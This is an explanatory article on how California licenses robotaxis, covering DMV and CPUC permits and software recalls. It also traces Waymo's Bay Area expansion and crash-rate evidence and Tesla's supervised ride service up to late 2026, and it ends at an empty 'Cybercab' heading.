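# Uber, Nuro and Lucid's driverless robotaxi, Waymo and Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2026

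## What a robotaxi needs before it can carry paying passengers in California

On 24 November 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber, the self-driving developer Nuro and the electric-car maker Lucid began testing robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat in the Silicon Valley cities of Sunnyvale, Mountain View, Palo Alto and Los Altos. They plan to open the service to the public early in 2027, according to Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026). Earlier that month, California barred Waymo, the Alphabet company that already sells driverless rides in the region, from the state's freeways. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

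A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving. To run one in California, a company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it and charge them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversees defects and recalls.

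### When software counts as the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road constantly and catch whatever the software misses. A Level 3 system does the driving but may need a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, and if something fails, it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on anyone to step in. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the system can drive. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

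California's self-driving permits apply only to systems at Level 3 or above. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis at Level 3, 4 or 5. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for other road users, reacting to them and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A Level 2 system falls outside the definition, so a company can put one on the road without a DMV self-driving permit.

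California's testing-permit rules cover any car whose makers built it "with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, even if a person sits behind the wheel to monitor it. As a result, one car with software steering and a person behind the wheel may need a testing permit while another does not. To decide whether the rules cover a car, the DMV may consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage. This leaves some room for argument over a supervised system whose maker promises that it will one day need no supervision.

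### Safety operators and remote staff

In the early stages of testing, a safety operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and takes over immediately if needed. The California DMV calls this person a test driver. It requires test drivers to have held a licence for the past three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone in that time, and to have had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must also train them, including in how to recover from hazardous situations.

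Once the operator leaves the car, staff elsewhere still support it. The DMV divides these staff into remote assistants and remote drivers. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when its software cannot handle a situation, and can set it a new goal or tell it to stop. If a fallen tree blocks a street, the assistant might suggest another route, but the software would still steer and brake. Assistants need only an ordinary driving licence and the company's training. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance in real time, and needs a DMV permit in his or her own name.

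Remote help depends on the connection and the number of people on duty. The DMV therefore asks each company for the average and longest delay on the link between car and assistant, and for a redundant communications network. The company must also explain how it calculates the number of assistants it needs at any time, though the section on remote assistants sets no ratio of staff to cars. When police or firefighters call, someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds.

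### The DMV's three permits

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced that it had adopted revised rules for autonomous vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a safety operator, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. For ordinary passenger cars, it must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase.

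**Drivered testing** requires the company to test its cars under controlled conditions before they go on public roads, and to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Employees may ride, and so may members of the public if they pay nothing and the manufacturer receives no compensation for the ride. Under that wording, a partner could not pay the manufacturer on the passenger's behalf either.

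Before **driverless testing**, the company must have driven 50,000 autonomous miles under the first permit, spread throughout the operational design domain, and must certify that the system is Level 4 or 5. It must also tell local authorities which roads and how many cars it will use, and give police and fire services a plan for dealing with a car that has no driver. It still cannot charge fares. The Lucid cars reached this stage in November, and the partners' employees are due to ride in them next, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

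A **deployment permit** takes the cars out of the testing programme, so the DMV's ban on fares no longer applies. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 miles of driverless testing for a car that needs no driver. The manufacturer must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its approved domain and that it records its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV must give public notice at least 30 days before it approves the application.

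The mileage requirement is easy to meet, since twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. The safety case is harder, because the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", and the rules do not define that phrase, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV may bring in outside experts to help it judge the case.

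A deployment permit also covers only particular areas, types of road, hours and models of car. The company has to amend the permit to add a city, freeways or a second model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The California DMV requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case before it will consider the change.

The DMV's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that installs self-driving technology in a car someone else built, so the software developer in a partnership can hold these permits even if it has never made a car.

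### The CPUC's permits and the charter-party carrier permit

A DMV permit does not replace a CPUC permit, and the 2026 rewrite left the commission's robotaxi requirements unchanged, as Covington notes. The CPUC has four programmes, two of which are pilots that let a company carry the public on a test basis. In the drivered pilot, a safety operator must be present, the company may not collect fares, and strangers may not share a car (CPUC, 2022). The driverless pilot removes the operator but keeps the other two limits, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022). Companies may charge fares and offer shared rides under the two deployment programmes, drivered and driverless, which the CPUC created in November 2020 (CPUC, 2020).

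All four rest on a much older kind of licence, the charter-party carrier permit. It lets companies such as limousine firms and airport car services charge passengers for prebooked rides in cars driven by people. A company that wants to charge for rides in self-driving cars must also hold this authority, as either a Class P permit or a Class A certificate. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists self-driving permits under each company's charter-party number.

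The charter-party permit alone does not cover autonomous vehicles. A Level 2 car does not count as autonomous, however much of the steering its software does. A company with this permit can therefore charge fares from its first day, with no test miles and no safety case, as long as every car has an attentive human driver. Tesla sells its Bay Area rides this way. The disadvantage is that the company must pay a driver for every car on the road.

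| Permit | Agency | Person in the driver's seat | Who may ride | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | DMV | Safety operator | Employees; the public with a CPUC pilot permit | No |
| Driverless testing | DMV | None needed | Employees; the public with a CPUC pilot permit | No |
| Deployment (Level 4 car) | DMV | None needed | The public, with a CPUC permit | Only with a CPUC deployment permit |
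| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Safety operator | The public, one party at a time | No |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | None needed | The public, one party at a time | No |
| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Safety operator | The public, shared rides allowed | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | None needed | The public, shared rides allowed | Yes |
| Charter-party carrier | CPUC | Human driver | The public, by advance booking | Yes |

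### From first test to first fare: an example

Suppose an imaginary company, Tern, fits its own Level 4 system to ten electric cars and wants to sell driverless rides in one Bay Area city.

1. Tern tries the cars on a closed course that imitates the city's streets, for which it needs no permit. It then sends the DMV its safety case, its proof of insurance and a fee of $3,600, which covers up to ten cars and twenty operators. With a *drivered testing permit* it makes its first supervised trip on a public road. Only staff ride.
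2. Tern would like to hear what residents think of the ride. It obtains a *charter-party carrier permit* and a *drivered pilot permit* from the CPUC, and residents travel free with an operator at the wheel.
3. At 100 miles a day per car, the fleet reaches 50,000 miles after 50 days. Tern applies to the DMV for a *driverless testing permit*, and when the permit arrives the operators get out. Staff ride first.
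4. A *driverless pilot permit* from the CPUC lets residents back in, still free of charge.
5. After another 50 days the cars have 50,000 driverless miles behind them. Tern applies for the DMV's *deployment permit*, waits out the public notice and answers the agency's questions.
6. With that in hand, Tern could ask the CPUC for a drivered deployment permit and charge for rides with an operator on board. It wants the seat empty, so it applies for a *driverless deployment permit*. The next passenger pays.

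The driving alone takes Tern 100 days. A bigger fleet would shorten that, but not the time the agencies take. The California DMV allows itself ten business days to check that a testing permit application is complete, and it sets no deadline for the substantive review that follows. For a deployment application, the completeness check alone can take 30 business days.

### What happens when the software has a defect

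The manufacturer certifies that its car meets federal safety standards, and federal regulators do not license the self-driving system before it goes on the road. If the manufacturer later finds a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA and fix it. A fix that changes the code is called a software recall, and the cars don't have to go back to a garage if the company can send the new version over the air.

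The manufacturer files the recall itself. Waymo called its two November filings "voluntary" in a statement included in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), meaning that NHTSA had not ordered them. A company must still file within five working days of determining that a defect exists. The filing is called a Part 573 report, after the section of the federal regulations that requires it. It identifies the vehicles, estimates how many have the defect, describes the fault and the danger it creates, gives the dates on which the company learned of the problem, and sets out the remedy. In California, a company with a deployment permit must send the DMV a copy on the same day.

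Sometimes a company has to report a defect before it knows how to fix it. It can then adopt an interim remedy, a temporary measure that keeps the cars away from the danger until engineers have a permanent fix. Waymo had no final fix when it filed its report on closed freeway lanes, so its cars are staying off freeways for now, as Hale reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

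A fleet can keep operating during a federal recall because the recall requires the manufacturer to repair the cars but does not by itself take them off the road. However, under Article 3.8 the California DMV may immediately suspend a deployment permit if the cars have an open recall of their driving system, though only for the cars that the recall covers. It can also impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, fewer types of road or a safety operator in the car. The company may ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate order, and the order stays in force while the company waits.

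## How Waymo built its Bay Area service, up to October 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and brought it to San Francisco in 2022, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, and it reached San José two years later.

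### Free rides, then fares

The DMV gave Waymo California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018, but the company kept operators in its San Francisco cars for several more years. From August 2021, selected residents could ride free with an operator at the wheel. In early 2022, the CPUC let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for rides with an operator on board. That November, it admitted Waymo to its driverless pilot, in which rides were free.

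To charge for those rides, Waymo had to file an advice letter, a type of application the CPUC borrowed from its regulation of utilities. The commissioners vote on a company's first request for driverless deployment. Waymo filed on 12 December 2022, and the commissioners approved the request on 10 August 2023, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The approval covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, just to the south.

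Cruise was ahead at that point. It had applied in November 2021 and won approval on 2 June 2022, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. At first it could charge for rides only at night and in part of the city. The August 2023 vote lifted those limits, and for about ten weeks two companies could sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

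### Cruise's suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but it stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It never resumed paid rides in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

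The suspension left Waymo as the only company that could charge for driverless rides in California. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. It found that Waymo's cars had crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's considerably more often.

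### Down the Peninsula to San José

In January 2024 the DMV approved Waymo's next expansion, which covered part of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula (the strip of cities between San Francisco and San José). CPUC staff approved it on 1 March in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). Opponents asked the commissioners to review the staff decision, but the commissioners upheld it on 20 June.

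Later that month Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco, so anyone with the app could order a car. In August 2024 it added Daly City, Broadmoor and Colma, its first service area on the Peninsula, according to Waymo's *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders* (2024). In May 2025 Waymo received permission to expand as far as San José. The CPUC (2025) received no protests that time and 23 letters in support.

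| Area added | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| More of the Peninsula; part of Los Angeles | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula; San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California; the Ojai van | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

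The first application took longest partly because it needed a vote. CPUC staff can approve later changes without one if the changes fit the existing rules. Cruise's first application had taken 209 days.

Until November 2025, public riders travelled only on surface streets, which made a trip from San Francisco to San José very slow. Waymo then began offering freeway rides and opened the whole Peninsula in one continuous service area, according to its announcement, *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025). Its employees had already been taking freeway rides for more than a year. At first, only some customers got access, and the app offered a freeway route only when it was "meaningfully faster", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

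Waymo began serving San José's airport at the same time, with pickups at both terminals. It also obtained a permit for San Francisco International during 2025 (Waymo, *2025 year in review*, 2025). Rides there began in January 2026, for some customers at first, and only to and from the rental car centre, which a train links to the terminals.

Freeway rides have been the least reliable part of the service. Waymo suspended them from May to late July 2026 because of how its cars behaved in construction zones, and California barred them in November.

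### The August 2026 approval

On 14 August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's largest expansion so far. The new territory includes six more Bay Area counties: Alameda, Contra Costa, Marin, Napa, Solano and Sonoma. It also includes Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

The CPUC staff reviewed Waymo's passenger safety plan, which covers topics including how riders identify the right car, how they reach Waymo staff during a trip, and what the company does if someone outside the car threatens them. The CPUC staff did not assess how well the cars drive, because the DMV had done that the previous November. In May they had asked for more detail on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo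 account holders in California must be at least 18.

San Diego's public transport agency and its taxicab committee protested, both fearing harm to the taxi trade. The agency also worried that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and it wanted cities to have a say in whether robotaxis could operate there at all. The CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that the commission had already settled the other points in 2020, when it refused to give cities, including those in the Bay Area, a veto.

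The approval did not start service in any of these places, and Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area but when will it start* found no launch date for the six counties. On 27 October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new service area across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Two weeks later, *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (Khalid, 2026) reported that commuters around San José had gained another way to reach public transport, and that some residents were still wary of the cars.

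### How the Waymo Driver works

The Waymo Driver, the company's ADS, uses three main kinds of sensor. It uses cameras to recognise things by their colour or pattern, such as traffic lights, brake lights and signs. Lidar units send out laser pulses and time the reflections to produce a three-dimensional picture of nearby surfaces, in daylight or darkness. Radar does something similar with radio waves and produces a coarser picture, but it measures the speed of other vehicles directly and works better in rain and fog. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the system can often still detect an object when one type of sensor performs badly.

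Before Waymo opens an area, it drives the streets and builds a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, crossings, signals and speed limits. The car compares what its sensors detect with this map to work out its position more precisely than satellite navigation alone would allow. With the map, the software also does not have to work out the layout of every junction from scratch. The sensors have to detect anything that has changed since the map was last updated, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

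Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane and a cyclist is riding just ahead. The software identifies and tracks both, then predicts what each might do over the next few seconds. The van may stay put or pull away, and the cyclist will probably swing out to pass it. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, compares possible moves against those predictions. It might slow the car, let the cyclist go first and then follow round the van once the oncoming lane is clear. The system repeats this many times a second, so it changes the plan if the van's door opens.

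When the planner gets stuck, a remote assistant can help. Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in California between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or roughly one for every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, so remote assistance has been growing in proportion to the miles driven.

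This arrangement broke down on 20 December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. The Waymo Driver can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends staff a request to confirm this, and that evening so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service. San Diego's transport agency cited this incident in its protest.

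### From the Jaguar to the Ojai

For most of its time in the Bay Area, Waymo has used the fifth generation of this system, mounted on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. Each car has 29 cameras, five lidar units and six radar units. The sixth generation, which Waymo announced in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radar units and microphones that help it locate sirens. Waymo designed it to detect objects up to 500 metres away, work in a wider range of weather and cost less per car.

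The main sixth-generation vehicle is the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds and Waymo equips in Arizona. It has sliding doors, a flat floor and more passenger room than the Jaguar. The August approval let Waymo use the Ojai for paid rides in California, and five days later Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

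In July 2026 Waymo began testing its second sixth-generation vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in self-driving mode with a specialist behind the wheel.

### Cars, rides and miles

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of a $5 billion loan (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also hoped to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, so it would have had to add about 3,500 in the last weeks of the year to reach 8,000.

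Waymo does not publish the size of its Bay Area fleet. At the start of September, Herger (2026) reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Bloomberg estimated the fleet at more than 1,200 cars and the service area at over 330 square miles. The fleet would be about a third of the cars in Bloomberg's national breakdown, and larger than in any other city.

Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In February, when it was expanding from six areas to ten, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year (Liedtke, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*). California alone has since come close to 400,000 rides a week, so the February figure is well out of date.

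Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was its busiest month in the state and 50% above September 2025. July and August were slower, averaging about 288,000 rides a week by Hubbard's calculation, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's.

The public version of the CPUC data redacts trips by location, so no Bay Area ride figure is available. If rides split between the Bay Area and Los Angeles in the same proportion as Bloomberg's fleet estimates, the Bay Area would have roughly 200,000 a week. This is a rough guess, because cars in the two regions may not be equally busy.

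State data also shows that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, 18% more than in the previous quarter, but Hubbard found that 47.9% of those miles had no passenger, up from 41.1%. The fleet may have grown faster than demand over the summer, or Waymo may have been sending cars to prepare for new areas.

Mileage is the only measure Waymo publishes for the Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 82.4 million miles there without a human driver. The five regions in Waymo's safety statistics total 271.3 million miles, and only Phoenix had more than the Bay Area.

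### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have compared its crash rate with human drivers' several times as its mileage has grown. They start with the crashes that companies must report to NHTSA under a 2021 federal order, keep those that happened with no human driver, and divide the number by the miles driven. They count every crash in which something hit a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault.

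The researchers calculate the benchmark crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers also raise the human injury rate to account for them.

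Two of these comparisons appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues (2024) studied 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

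Waymo applies the same method to the statistics on its website. The version with data up to June 2026 gives these rates for crashes in which anyone was injured:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
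| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end injury collisions were only about half below the expected number, at 88 compared with 169, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

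On 24 September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. This is its most striking claim and the one based on the fewest events. The company gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies three for its cars and 58 for human drivers. By the same calculation, two of the three were in San Francisco.

With so few crashes, chance has a large effect on Waymo's measured rate. Waymo's graphs include 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of underlying rates that would fit the number of crashes observed. The human benchmark comes from billions of miles, so nearly all of the uncertainty is in Waymo's rate. If the benchmark is treated as exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. For San Francisco alone the range is about 78% to 99%, so the reduction would be large even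 at the low end.

The exact figure is also uncertain because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If two of these cases were later classified as serious, the reduction would fall to 91%.

### The main objections to the evidence

**Waymo produced most of the safety data.** Its staff wrote the two journal papers and run the website. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in March that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. In reply, Waymo points to the peer review of its methods and to its published crash lists and mileage, which outsiders can use to repeat the calculation.

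Researchers at IIHS, an outside group, made their own comparison using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

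The overall reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS included crashes that damaged only property, so its city figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's injury rates, but they suggest that Waymo's advantage is smaller for minor collisions. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because companies don't have to report it, and it concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet.

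**The benchmark may be too easy to beat.** It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company wanted a higher standard based on a "nominal safe driver" and warned against comparing its system only with people at their worst. Waymo now says the average driver is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis change safety on today's roads. It adds that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

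Studies with tougher benchmarks have still favoured Waymo. Chen and Shladover compared Waymo with professional ride-hail drivers. Di Lillo and colleagues, in work by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model vehicles. These were liability claims, so they also give some indication of who was responsible.

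The size of the human benchmark still affects the results, especially in the Bay Area. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the reduction there looks much larger. The adjustment for unreported crashes has a smaller effect, raising the overall reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%.

**Deaths are too rare to compare.** The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with an average record might have about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo accepts that this is too few for a statistically reliable result, and it counts fatal crashes among the serious ones rather than reporting them separately. As indirect evidence, it cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated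 its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash to begin, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

**Many of the miles were driven with nobody in the car.** In California, almost half of the recent mileage was empty. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, but Waymo says it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also notes that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, and that its airbags work whether or not anyone is on board.

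**The 95% claim is mainly evidence about the Jaguars on city streets.** Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison uses human crashes from the same areas, so it is fair for those streets but is weak evidence about others. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison. The figures also combine every version of the software and hardware, and they stop in June 2026, before the Ojai began carrying paying passengers in California.

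## Tesla's Bay Area ride service, from July 2025

Tesla began selling rides in the Bay Area at the end of July 2025 under the name Robotaxi, which it also uses for its driverless service in Texas and Florida. In California, a driver sits behind the wheel of every car and supervises Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to car owners. The CPUC treats that software as a Level 2 system, so Tesla runs the service on a charter-party carrier permit and has no self-driving permit from the commission.

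### Drivers, service area and fares

The CPUC granted Tesla the charter-party permit in March 2025. Tesla first planned to use it to carry employees, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla Gets Permit to Ferry Passengers in CA*. On 24 July, Tesla told the commission that it would also carry employees' friends and families and some members of the public. It widened the service area to stretch from Sausalito and Berkeley in the north to Los Gatos in the south, as Fuentes, Pena and Behle (2025) reported in *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. The CPUC had no objection as long as the cars were not autonomous and a human drove them.

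The cars are Model Ys, Tesla's mid-sized electric SUV. In May 2026, every paid ride in California still had a Tesla monitor on board, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. Tesla did not count the Bay Area when it said at its shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 that its Robotaxi service covered eight cities, all in Texas and Florida, as 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*.

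The size of Tesla's Bay Area fleet is uncertain. Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, must give the CPUC safety and trip data, but Tesla is exempt because its service doesn't count as autonomous, according to Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* (2026). Around the end of 2025, Tesla had registered about 1,650 cars and 800 drivers under its charter-party permit. Since each car needs a driver, no more than about 800 could have been on the road at once. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Bay Area and Austin fleets totaled more than 500 cars.

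Tesla has charged much less than its competitors. The price-comparison company Obi sampled Bay Area fares in December 2025 and found an average of $8.17 for Tesla and $19.69 for Waymo, though Tesla's customers waited longer for a car. Tesla has to pay a driver for every trip, so its low fares are not evidence of low costs.

### Has Tesla applied for a driverless permit?

Tesla has held a DMV permit to test with a safety operator since 2014. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists Tesla among 30 companies with that permit in March 2025, but not among those allowed to test without an operator or to deploy vehicles. Tesla's listing was unchanged a year later.

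The agencies have also answered the question directly several times. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) and other news reports give these answers:

| Date | Agency | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CPUC | Tesla has not applied to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles, with or without a driver | Fuentes and colleagues |
| July 2025 | DMV | Tesla has not applied for driverless testing or deployment | Fuentes and colleagues |
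| February 2026 | DMV | Tesla has not applied for any further permits | Reuters |
| March 2026 | CPUC | Tesla's system is Level 2, and it has no autonomous vehicle permit from the commission | Electrek |
| May 2026 | DMV | No new application from Tesla for driverless testing | Kothari |

As of May 2026, Tesla had neither received nor applied for permission to test or deploy without a driver. It may have applied since, but there is no sign that it has. In December, Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the Cybercab's next markets. The CPUC's online table of self-driving permits has no entry for Tesla, but this is weaker evidence because the table also lacks the permit Nuro received in May.

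Tesla was also far from being able to apply. According to Reuters, it recorded no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, the sixth straight year without any, and only 562 since 2016. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) shows that all permit holders together drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

Tesla's paid trips do not count towards the 50,000 test miles it needs, so it would have to drive those miles without charging fares. A fleet of its size could do so within weeks, so the mileage requirement alone does not explain why Tesla has not applied.

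Musk has often blamed California's slow approval process. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not." In its comments on the DMV's draft rules in 2025, Tesla questioned the minimum mileage and the need to test on California's own roads, and called the reporting of crashes and system failures "overly burdensome". On an earnings call that October, Musk gave a different reason for the slow expansion, saying Tesla was "paranoid about safety" and could probably "just let it loose" in new cities but did not want to take the chance.

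Musk has promised for years that Tesla's cars will drive themselves, so the DMV could argue that its testing rules already cover the Bay Area cars. So far the state has let Tesla treat them as ordinary cars with drivers.

### How Full Self-Driving works

Tesla's driving system relies on cameras, without lidar or radar. Eight cameras on the Model Y cover the whole area around the car and send video to an onboard computer. A neural network, a program trained on examples, uses that video to control steering, acceleration and braking.

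Engineers call this approach end-to-end because one trained system covers every step from the camera image to the controls. Until early 2024, Tesla's engineers wrote much of the driving behaviour by hand, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code with rules for situations such as stop signs and lane changes. They then replaced most of that code with a network trained on video from customers' cars. During training, the network receives a clip and outputs a path. The training program compares the path with what a good human driver did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training on many millions of clips, the network can often handle scenes that were not among them.

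Tesla's network can learn from drivers' examples to slow down and wait when a cyclist swings out to pass a stopped van, even if no engineer wrote a rule for that situation. But engineers may struggle to find out why the network made a mistake, and retraining it to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere.

Tesla had 1.7 million paying users of Full Self-Driving by December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Their driving gives Tesla plenty of examples to learn from. On 21 November, Tesla began sending them version 15 in North America. Tesla says that, by its own measure, this version is 25 times better than the last at handling critical safety situations.

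The supervised and unsupervised versions use the same basic technology. In the supervised version, the person in the driver's seat is responsible for catching every mistake. The unsupervised version runs without that person, so Tesla restricts it to chosen areas and has remote staff who can move a stuck car.

### The Cybercab

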